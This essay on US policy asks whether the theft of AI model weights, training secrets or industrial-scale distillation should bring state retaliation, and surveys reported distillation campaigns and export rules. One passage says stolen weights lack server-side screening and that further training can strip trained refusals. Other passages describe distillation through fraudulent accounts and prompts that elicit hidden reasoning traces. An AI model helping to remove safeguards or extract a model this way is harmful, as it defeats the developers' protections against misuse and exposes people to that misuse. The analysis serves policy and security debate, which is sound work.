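# Red Lines for AI Theft: Model Weights, Training Secrets and Distillation

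## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what a red line is

A rival could take several things from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. It could copy a finished model, find out how the developer trained it, or ask the model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers. Since 2025, American companies and officials have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of taking answers in this way on a large scale, and US policymakers have been arguing over how to punish it. A state that hopes to prevent any of these acts by threats has to decide beforehand, at least privately, which of them should bring retaliation.

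### Training, weights and outputs

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on an enormous collection of numbers called weights. The developer starts with arbitrary weights and runs a training process that adjusts them a little at a time until the model does well at the tasks set for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model.

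Training has two phases, described in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In pre-training, the model works through huge datasets, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict what comes next in text. Post-training then refines the model. Part of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates high-quality solutions. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. Imitation helps with reinforcement learning because a model that has imitated good solutions can solve more of the hard problems, which gives it more successes to learn from.

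Most customers never get access to the file. They use an API, an interface through which their programs send prompts to the model and receive its outputs, while the developer, or a cloud company such as Amazon, runs the model on its own machines. This lets the developer sell the model's outputs without handing over the model. Many recent models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide this reasoning trace and show only the answer.

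### Copying the weights

Weight theft means copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems without permission. The thief has to get into those systems, either by breaking into the network or with help from someone who works for the developer, and then move a very large file out.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, describes this as immediate, deployable capability, because the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would detect and handle AI-related threats, quotes RAND's earlier argument that weights condense computing power, prepared data and algorithmic work into one object, and that in some cases a thief may be able to use the full model at a tiny fraction of its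 training cost. The thief still needs many advanced chips to serve a large model to many users, and the stolen model becomes outdated as the developer trains successors. The developer also can't supervise the thief's use of the model, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, warns that stolen weights may come without any safeguards.

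The victim still has its own copy and can keep selling access to it, but it has lost exclusivity. Traces of the theft are mostly on the victim's own systems, in records of who logged in, what they accessed, and how much data they transferred out. Those records help only if the victim kept them and somebody checks them. Once the thief runs the copy privately on its own machines, outsiders may have nothing further to see.

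### Learning the methods

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights and define them broadly as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This knowledge may concern pre-training (architectures, ways of cleaning data, laws that predict how performance grows with size), post-training, or running a finished model cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything the field already knows.

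Training secrets can be easy to steal. Weights sit in one place, but a training method exists in code, internal documents, slides and the heads of the people who use it. The RAND team catalogued 44 ways such knowledge can get out. The twenty experts they consulted rated routes through people, such as recruitment by a foreign service or careless talk, as highly feasible for adversaries at every skill level. The team gives the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, part of the design behind today's language models, which is so compact an idea that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other secrets are much larger. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and stealing it looks much more like stealing weights.

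Someone who takes training secrets gets a recipe, which is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, but with them can be used for every later model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that made chatbots far more usable. A rival that had obtained the method before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. One rough measure of how much methods matter in general is that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Over twelve months that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, so a rival that gained a year of such progress at once would get from its existing chips what would otherwise have taken nearly three times as many.

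A developer whose training secret is stolen still knows the secret but loses some of its lead. How much it loses depends on how soon others would have found the same idea, which may be weeks or years. The theft often leaves no trace. A conversation isn't recorded in a server log, some training tricks leave no visible sign in the finished model, and a rival that starts using a method may have discovered it independently.

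### Training on the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its original form the student learned from more than the teacher's answers. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains, it learned from the teacher's probability distribution over possible outputs. Suppose the prompt is "It barked, so it was a". The teacher might give "dog" a probability of 0.90, "fox" 0.06 and "seal" 0.03, with the rest spread thinly over everything else. A student that sees only the right answer learns "dog". A student that sees the probabilities learns as well that a fox is a fair guess and a teapot is not. In symbols, training adjusts the student so as to make this quantity small:

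loss(x) = − Σ p_T(y | x) · log p_S(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over every possible output y, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that output. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A developer can do this easily with its own models. An outsider who uses an API normally gets text and no probabilities, so the usual method today is to collect prompts and answers in bulk and train the student to produce the same answers. Each answer is a random draw from the teacher's distribution, so over very many draws the training moves the student towards the same target as the formula, but with more noise. The number of answers therefore matters a good deal. Reasoning traces also matter a good deal, where the distiller can get them, because they show the student how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

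People now also use "distillation" for practices in which the student need not copy the teacher's prose. CNAS lists two. A developer can have a strong model clean its training data by removing duplicates, errors and subtly bad reasoning, or have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading requires a strong model when the work is hard to check, such as a whole codebase rewritten in another programming language, but not when it is simple arithmetic like 1 + 2 = 3. A student trained this way learns from the teacher's judgements of its work. It seems to me debatable at best whether that is "training on the outputs" in the ordinary sense, and a state that means to punish distillation would have to decide whether it is.

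Distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as the image-generation company Black Forest Labs did with its premium model, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same with OpenAI's models. Companies also commonly distil each other's models. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's courtroom testimony that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", his own firm xAI included. US officials object to adversarial distillation, which they also call "industrial-scale" or "malicious" distillation. This means distilling a rival's model against its developer's terms, usually through disguised accounts. CNAS limits the term to work done for a foreign adversary or for firms under its jurisdiction, so the same prompts from a different customer might be ordinary business.

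An adversarial distiller obtains accounts that the developer would refuse if it knew who was asking, and keeps them open long enough to collect a useful amount of text. It does not have to break into anything. It ends up with a dataset and, after paying for training, a student model with its own weights. The student may come close to the teacher in the skills the distiller chose to ask about, but the distiller does not obtain the developer's weights, source code or methods. The developer also collects fees for the queries, though CNAS reckons that the cost of helping a competitor outweighs them.

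Distillation through an API also leaves a record with the company that serves the model. The record shows what the prompts asked for, which accounts, payment methods and network addresses they came from, and how the traffic behaved over time. It can be incomplete, because a distiller may spread its requests over the developer and several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of the traffic. Even so, it is usually much more evidence than a developer has when a training method leaks.

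### The parts of a red line

A red line is an act that a state says or implies it will retaliate against. Red lines are a form of deterrence by punishment, which tries to prevent an act by threatening retaliation. Better locks and stricter account checks instead try to make the act hard to carry out. To work, a red line needs a named act, a way to detect it, a threatened response, and credibility, which means the other side has some reason to believe the threat.

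The prohibited act can be hard to define. "Copying our weights" is fairly precise, but "learning our methods" could mean anything from reading a stolen code repository to holding a job interview, and "training on our outputs" describes something much of the AI industry does.

Once a theft is detected, the next problem is attribution, which involves both establishing who did it and proving it to others. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda drawn up with more than twenty experts from industry, government and civil society, says that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source but has more trouble producing proof that the public will find credible. Without such proof, a government can still retaliate, but it will find it harder to win its allies' support, and the accused state can keep denying responsibility.

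A red line does not have to be fully public. Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a short public declaration that is deliberately less specific. They also warn that a government that formally lists its AI assets as strategic targets tells adversaries what is worth stealing.

### The responses available

The mildest response is to name the culprit in public. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA did roughly this in September 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports their warning that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

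Prosecutors can also indict individuals, for stealing trade secrets or for gaining unauthorised access to computers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* doubts that this achieves much on its own, because US courts can seldom reach a defendant in China. It proposes a sequence of economic measures instead:

- The Commerce Department puts the firm on the Entity List, its list of foreign firms that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. The legal test is low: "reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts, that the firm acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. The listing does not stop a firm from renting computing power abroad, and listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.
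- The president creates a sanctions programme for the misappropriation of AI capabilities. It could bar US cloud companies from supplying the firm with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of executives, engineers and the operators of the disguised accounts.
- The Treasury imposes full blocking sanctions on the firm itself, which cut it off from dealings with Americans and extend automatically to companies in which it owns at least half.

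China could respond to any of these steps by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and the United States has little capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths.

Responses stronger than economic measures include cyber operations against the taker's systems, for instance to destroy a stolen file, and, at the extreme, military force. Just Security's sequence ends with much milder measures than either, and Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples of a response to weight theft. A threat of force over a copied file would clearly be hard to believe unless the file were thought to matter to a country's survival.

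### The public record so far

Weight theft is what people most readily call theft, and it has the least public evidence. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

No public report appears to confirm the theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer. The nearest case in 2026 was a pair of breaches in October at Fireworks AI, a California company that hosts and customises models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's notice of 9 November listed unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data the intruders reached. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also reports that the breach affected model weights, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets and "other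 AI-related data". Weights have therefore probably leaked from a hosting company. The intruders were criminals after money, and Fireworks attributed the breaches to a wider series of attacks aimed at hijacking and reselling access to models.

That silence is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A competent thief would not reveal the theft, and a victim might not know about it or might choose not to disclose it. The experts Gekker and colleagues interviewed consistently reported that states were actively targeting US AI capabilities.

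US policy is even less developed. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues found no clear government commitment to protect privately owned AI systems, no stated consequences for attacking them, and no office responsible for working out such consequences. Their experts ranked a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. The government had already come closer to a public threat over distillation, which copies a model's answers, than over copying the model itself. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum that described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly based in China, and previewed steps to hold them accountable.

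## The case for a red line at stolen weights, with or without training methods

The simplest red line would cover only the theft of model weights. Under it, a government would threaten to retaliate against any state that copied the weights of a leading American model, and would leave stolen training methods and distillation to the courts, export officials or the companies. A wider line would also cover algorithmic secrets, because a rival that learns a training method can use it in every model it builds afterwards. Supporters of both lines largely agree about weights, but they disagree about whether a threat of retaliation can protect algorithmic secrets as well as it can protect weights.

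### Why weights make a clear line

Weights are a single, very large file, and someone has either copied it or not. Customers don't need the file, since they can buy the model's answers through the API, and most of the developer's staff can work without reading it. An outsider would have to break into the developer's systems or get help from an insider to copy it, and a government accused of doing either would struggle to find an innocent explanation. If it were accused of stealing a training method, it could say that its own researchers had thought of it. If it were accused of distillation, it could say that the customer had paid for the answers.

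The file also gives a rival almost everything it needs to run a model that is expensive to build. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival with the file needs only the architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. The rival may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

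RAND's other reason for starting with weights was that a developer has some chance of guarding them. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many researchers have to know it to do their jobs. Weights run to terabytes, so a transfer is easier to notice, and a developer can put them behind an interface that lets people use the model without copying it. The same features help a government define a punishable act, because an employee who changes jobs can't accidentally take the weights along from memory.

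A thief who steals the weights can also avoid much of the developer's protection against misuse. A developer typically trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs on its servers to screen prompts and answers. The screening programs aren't in the weights file, so the thief doesn't get them. The thief can remove most of the trained refusals by training the model further on examples of compliance. This matters most for models with military uses. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that was then unavailable to the public, and argued that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

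Inadequate security is another reason to threaten consequences for theft. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. If a determined state can steal the weights, a government that wants to prevent the theft has to deter that state from trying.

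A theft of weights also can't be undone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a scenario in which a US developer halts work on a very powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready, and a foreign state then steals the weights with an insider's help. The foreign state might lose control of the model, or keep control and use it for cyber and military attacks. By then the US government would have few options beyond negotiating with everyone who held a copy. The paper therefore focuses mostly on prevention, including better security, diplomacy with the suspected attacker and operations to disrupt the attack before it succeeds.

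A red line fits well on that list, since a threat also has to work before the theft. But retaliating after a theft won't bring the file back. The government would be accepting the consequences of retaliation mainly to protect its next model, so a rival might reasonably wonder whether it would retaliate.

### Who holds the weights-only view

Few people seem to argue outright that a state should retaliate only for stolen weights. More often, people rank weights first for some other purpose, and a reader can infer a red line from that ranking.

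RAND's report covers only measures that companies can take themselves, not government action or responses to a theft. RAND says that architecture, training data and source code are also important to protect, but leaves them out to keep the study manageable. Anyone who cites the report in favour of a weights-only red line is using its reasoning to support a conclusion that RAND did not draw.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* comes closer by treating stolen weights as one of three national security emergencies and recommending that the government settle in advance on "red-lines" or "triggers" for its emergency plans. Officials would use these triggers to decide when to start their own response, but deterring a foreign government also requires telling it what will happen to it. Gekker and colleagues did connect weight theft with sanctions, but only as an example of what a wider policy might contain.

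The same ordering appears in *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Chinese spies steadily collect American algorithmic secrets without provoking much of a response, but when they steal the weights of a leading model, the US president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer. This suggests that a red line at weights comes naturally to people who imagine the crisis in detail, though the story isn't a recommendation or evidence of what a president would do.

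### The export control on closed weights

The United States once set a legal threshold for controlling model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a new category of controlled technology, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights the developer hasn't published). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control would initially apply to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

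A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to reach the threshold. A developer with 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. The threshold was therefore meant to cover only the largest training runs.

Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, unless an exception applied. A law firm's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, lists 18 foreign countries and territories, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, for which officials would have presumed approval. They would have presumed denial for everywhere else.

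The text of the rule, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), settled several questions that any red line around weights would also raise:

- Weights produced abroad could fall under the control if the facility that produced them used controlled American chips.
- Further training, or compressing the file, would not take a foreign-made model outside the control.
- The security requirements for approved data centres did not apply to the intentional publication of weights, data or code.
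- Those data centres had to store covered weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast information could leave through any interface that reached them.

The last requirement applied to any interface that could output enough data to copy the whole file in six months or less. The operator had to restrict such an interface to a narrow, well-defined API and secure that API against extraction. For a one-terabyte file, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 English words, per second. A popular chatbot's ordinary traffic could easily exceed that, so the requirement would have applied to much normal commercial use.

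The drafters also considered training methods and model outputs, but the new category that required an export licence was for weights. AGORA's copy of the security requirements puts "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-confidentiality category as weights, and it allows approved data centres to keep providing API access to models.

The rule never had any practical effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, gives the timeline. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the rule. On 13 May, under the Trump administration, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It did not rescind the rule for another year and a half, so the weights control remained legally in force but unenforced. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access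 to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025, which is a natural reading of Commerce's press release, but GAO found that the release had only begun the process.

Commerce rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The rescission notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the bureau had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. Commerce replaced the rule with tighter controls on chips, including a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. These controls could make stolen weights harder to use on a large scale, because a thief needs computing power to run them, but they don't mention the theft itself.

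On 12 June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated the models themselves, and even remote access to them, as subject to export control. Commerce had previously held that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. For the order, Commerce relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence, not on the weights category, which remained in the regulations. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported the end of the controls on 30 June.

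An export control would be an odd red line because it restricts where the owner of the weights may send them, and a foreign intelligence service stealing them would ignore it. At most, ECCN 4E091 would have let prosecutors charge an insider who sent the weights abroad with an export offence as well as theft. It was more useful as a definition, because a government that threatens retaliation over "frontier weights" has to say which models it means, and a developer can at least check its own records against a threshold of 10^26 operations.

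The number would have become outdated quickly, though. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, after two years a developer could match a 10^26 model with one-eighth of the computation. The new model would be just as worth stealing, but it would fall well below the threshold. A lasting red line would need a threshold that officials revise regularly, or one based on what the model can do.

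### Trouble at the edges of a weights-only line

A laboratory can have another company's weights without having stolen them. RAND judged that one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently by 2024, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, can download a file once it is circulating online. A sensible red line would therefore prohibit taking weights from their owner or directing somebody else to take them. Possession of a copy would be evidence, but a government would still need to show how the holder got it.

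The red line also has to specify which thefts count. The weights may be held by a cloud company or by a business that customises models for others, as at Fireworks AI in October 2026, and the intruders may be ordinary criminals. Retaliating against a state would make little sense unless it had ordered the theft or bought the stolen weights. An old or weak model also hardly seems worth a confrontation. With these exceptions, the line becomes something like "no state may take, or pay others to take, the unpublished weights of a leading American model". That is longer than "don't steal weights", but a foreign government could still understand it.

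A more serious worry is that a clear threat covering only weights could protect them while increasing the theft of whatever it doesn't cover. If the United States announces that it will retaliate for stolen weights and is silent about training methods, a rival might conclude that stealing methods is safe, and move its spies from the data centre to the engineering team. The move would be easy, since much of the knowledge is outside the secure systems that hold the weights.

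One reply is that a red line doesn't have to be the only rule. Murder carries a heavier penalty than burglary, but few people conclude that burglary is allowed. The government can reserve its strongest response for stolen weights and still prosecute people who steal trade secrets. It can also keep the exact boundary secret, as Gekker and colleagues recommend. Another reply is that rivals already try to obtain methods and distil American models without a red line to encourage them. Both replies have some force, but they depend on the lesser penalties being real. So far, almost all the penalties for stealing methods have fallen on individuals, which is partly why some people want the red line to cover methods too.

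### Why some would add training methods

The best-known argument for treating training methods as at least as important as weights is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until earlier that year. Aschenbrenner accepts that stolen weights could be disastrous, especially if the model can do AI research, because the thief could use it to speed up its own programme. But he treats this as mainly a future danger and the loss of algorithmic secrets as a present one. The leading laboratories were then working out how to get beyond the limits of training on internet text, and they had largely stopped publishing their results. Aschenbrenner argued that a rival might fall well behind without those discoveries but would keep up if it stole them.

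A red line that covers only weights might protect the less lasting asset. A stolen model may be out of date within months, while a stolen training method carries over to the thief's later models and can be combined with the thief's own improvements. China has capable engineers and large companies, so it could use a good method in a way that a criminal gang could not. It is harder to say how much either the weights or the methods are worth to a rival.

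Lohn's testimony also treats methods as a target, listing model weights, "algorithms or tacit knowledge for training", and chips among the technology that China may want to steal. Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice and have never fully written down. Lohn's example is a machine for printing advanced chips, whose stolen designs are of limited use without engineers who have experience keeping it running. This used to offer some protection, because hackers can't copy knowledge that isn't recorded. But companies are now recording more of their working knowledge so that AI agents can use it, and Lohn warns that this puts more of it in files that hackers can steal.

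The testimony also bears on which thefts matter, because Lohn thinks China and the United States have different goals in AI. American companies want the most capable model at almost any price, while Chinese developers want wide use and offer free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop. For a state with that strategy, stealing a method that makes training or running a model cheaper could be very attractive, even if it never obtained the best American model.

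RAND has since published a separate study of training methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026), which catalogued the many ways such knowledge can leak. But like Aschenbrenner and Lohn, they mainly want better protection. Lohn asks for mandatory cybersecurity standards, and for assurances that developers can protect their technology before taxpayers help pay for it. The case for a red line at weights and methods therefore has much the same gap as the case for one at weights alone. Several people have explained why the theft would be serious, but justifying retaliation requires a further argument.

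### What has happened when someone took methods

There are at least recorded cases of stolen methods. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder took details about the design of the company's technology, though apparently no algorithms, training data or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been taken and that the hacker seemed to be an individual without ties to a government. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that OpenAI had not told law enforcement either.

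Nobody outside the company responded to the intrusion because nobody outside knew about it. Aschenbrenner was among the employees who worried about it, because a state such as China could have got in just as easily. Any red line around methods is weaker because a government can't punish a theft that the victim considers a private embarrassment and keeps secret. A company could also conceal a theft of weights, but it would probably find it harder to treat the loss of an entire model as a minor incident.

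The case of Linwei Ding went much further. Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022. To avoid detection, Ding pasted the contents into a notes program on a company laptop and converted them into PDFs. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the computers built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer for training and running large models. They did not include the weights of any Google model. Meanwhile, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. Google discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of 2023, after Ding had resigned.

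Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of each. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

Ding's conviction for economic espionage doesn't establish that a state directed the theft. The charge requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls, but not that the government ordered it. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to build world-class computing infrastructure. The evidence that convicted one engineer would be a weak basis for sanctions on the Chinese state, which could say that it had received his application but knew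 nothing about Google's files.

Companies accuse each other of similar things even when no foreign state is involved. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who was leaving for OpenAI, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok model. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI built its data centres. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but gave xAI a chance to rewrite it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI told them to do it or used what they took.

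If a court finds it hard to connect a departing employee's files to the new employer when both companies are in California, a government will find it even harder when the new employer is in Hangzhou. Even in the Ding case, where the evidence was unusually good, the public response was to prosecute one man.

### Whether a threat can protect knowledge

Employees take much of what a developer knows with them when they leave. An engineer who has spent three years learning which data mixtures fail can't forget it on changing jobs, and few people would want a rule that treated every job interview as potential espionage. Lohn proposes making the United States more attractive to foreign researchers so that fewer take their skills elsewhere. That seems a much better response than retaliating when a researcher goes home.

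Supporters of a wider line can reply that it needn't cover everything a person remembers. It might start with conduct like that in the Ding case, where Ding copied documents over many months, concealed it, and left records that a jury could examine. A threat could cover large-scale copying of code and internal documents for a state, as well as the recruitment of employees by intelligence services, and leave out ordinary hiring. It would also cover the theft of a complete training pipeline, probably among the most useful things a rival could take short of the weights.

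Training secrets are also hard to cover with a red line because they can become public, through a researcher's paper or a company's mistake. Lohn mentions the leak of source code for Anthropic's coding tool in spring 2026, and assumes that people in China would have combed through it. Reading what a company has accidentally put on the internet isn't theft in any useful sense. Any rule about methods would need to stop applying once a method became public, and officials would then have to work out whether a rival had learned it before or after that date.

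Rivals also discover training methods independently. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to train it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If DeepSeek had published nothing, American officials might well have taken the resemblance as proof of theft. Because a government can't easily tell theft from independent discovery, retaliating on that kind of evidence will sometimes mean punishing people for good research. The government then can't promise rivals that they will be safe if they don't steal, and deterrence requires that promise as much as the threat of punishment.

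The usual reply is that a government should act only on evidence of copying, such as intercepted messages, stolen files or a cooperating insider, and never on resemblance alone. That would avoid most false accusations, but it would leave the most compact ideas unprotected, since someone can pass on an insight like the attention mechanism in a conversation that produces no files. A red line that includes methods can therefore be fairly clear if it covers only bulk theft directed by a state. If it tries to cover every valuable idea, neither a rival nor the United States will know what counts as crossing it.

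## The case for punishing industrial-scale distillation

Distillation usually leaves better evidence than the theft of a training method, but the distiller has paid for the answers and hasn't broken into anything. Supporters of a red line at distillation accept this but argue that a large campaign run through false accounts still harms the United States, because it gives Chinese developers some of the capability that US chip export controls are meant to deny them. They want sanctions on the companies responsible.

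### The accusations from 2024 to 2026

The first signs came in 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought distillation was part of the explanation and claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI also said at the time that it had seen signs of distillation, but neither Sacks nor the company published the evidence.

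On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo reporting activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had used third-party routing services to get around its access restrictions. Google published its own findings the same day. It had counted more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning traces, as CNAS recounts, but it did not identify the culprit.

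The first detailed figures for named companies appeared on 23 February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges, mostly on reasoning and on grading answers against set criteria.
- Moonshot AI had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools.
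- MiniMax had over 13 million, on coding and tool use.

DeepSeek, the company most people associate with the dispute, therefore accounted for only about 1% of the traffic, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. But each of DeepSeek's requests may have been more valuable. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led there, a way to get the kind of reasoning trace that developers try to hide.

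The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic inferred coordination from other signs, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and identical patterns of use. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

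By the summer the US government was itself accusing named companies. In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official statement, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

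The agencies also wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered the campaigns. There is also some doubt about the details in the published advisory, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, and OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1.

In November Reuters described a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. The story, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), shows that people in China practise distillation openly. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper describing how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting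 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

Reuters also learned of talks in Chengdu in July, where US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection of outputs from American models could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. So the two governments already disagree about what distillation is, and Chinese officials would take an unexplained US threat to punish "distillation" as a threat against ordinary engineering.

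### Why supporters see an attack on the state

The most common argument is that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to limit Chinese developers' computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports sanctions, regards distillation as a loophole in those controls. When a Chinese developer uses an American model to write training data or grade its own model's attempts, the computation runs on American machines. As CNAS points out, this frees the developer's own chips for other work.

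Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the export controls also limit distillation. This is consistent with the loophole argument only if distillation reduces the computing power a Chinese developer needs but still leaves it needing a lot. That is plausible, since the student model still has to be trained. Punishing distillation would then support the chip controls but couldn't replace them.

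Anthropic also worries that distillation distorts the debate over export controls. If nobody knows about the campaigns, rapid progress in China looks like proof that engineers can innovate around a chip shortage, and politicians may conclude that the controls don't work.

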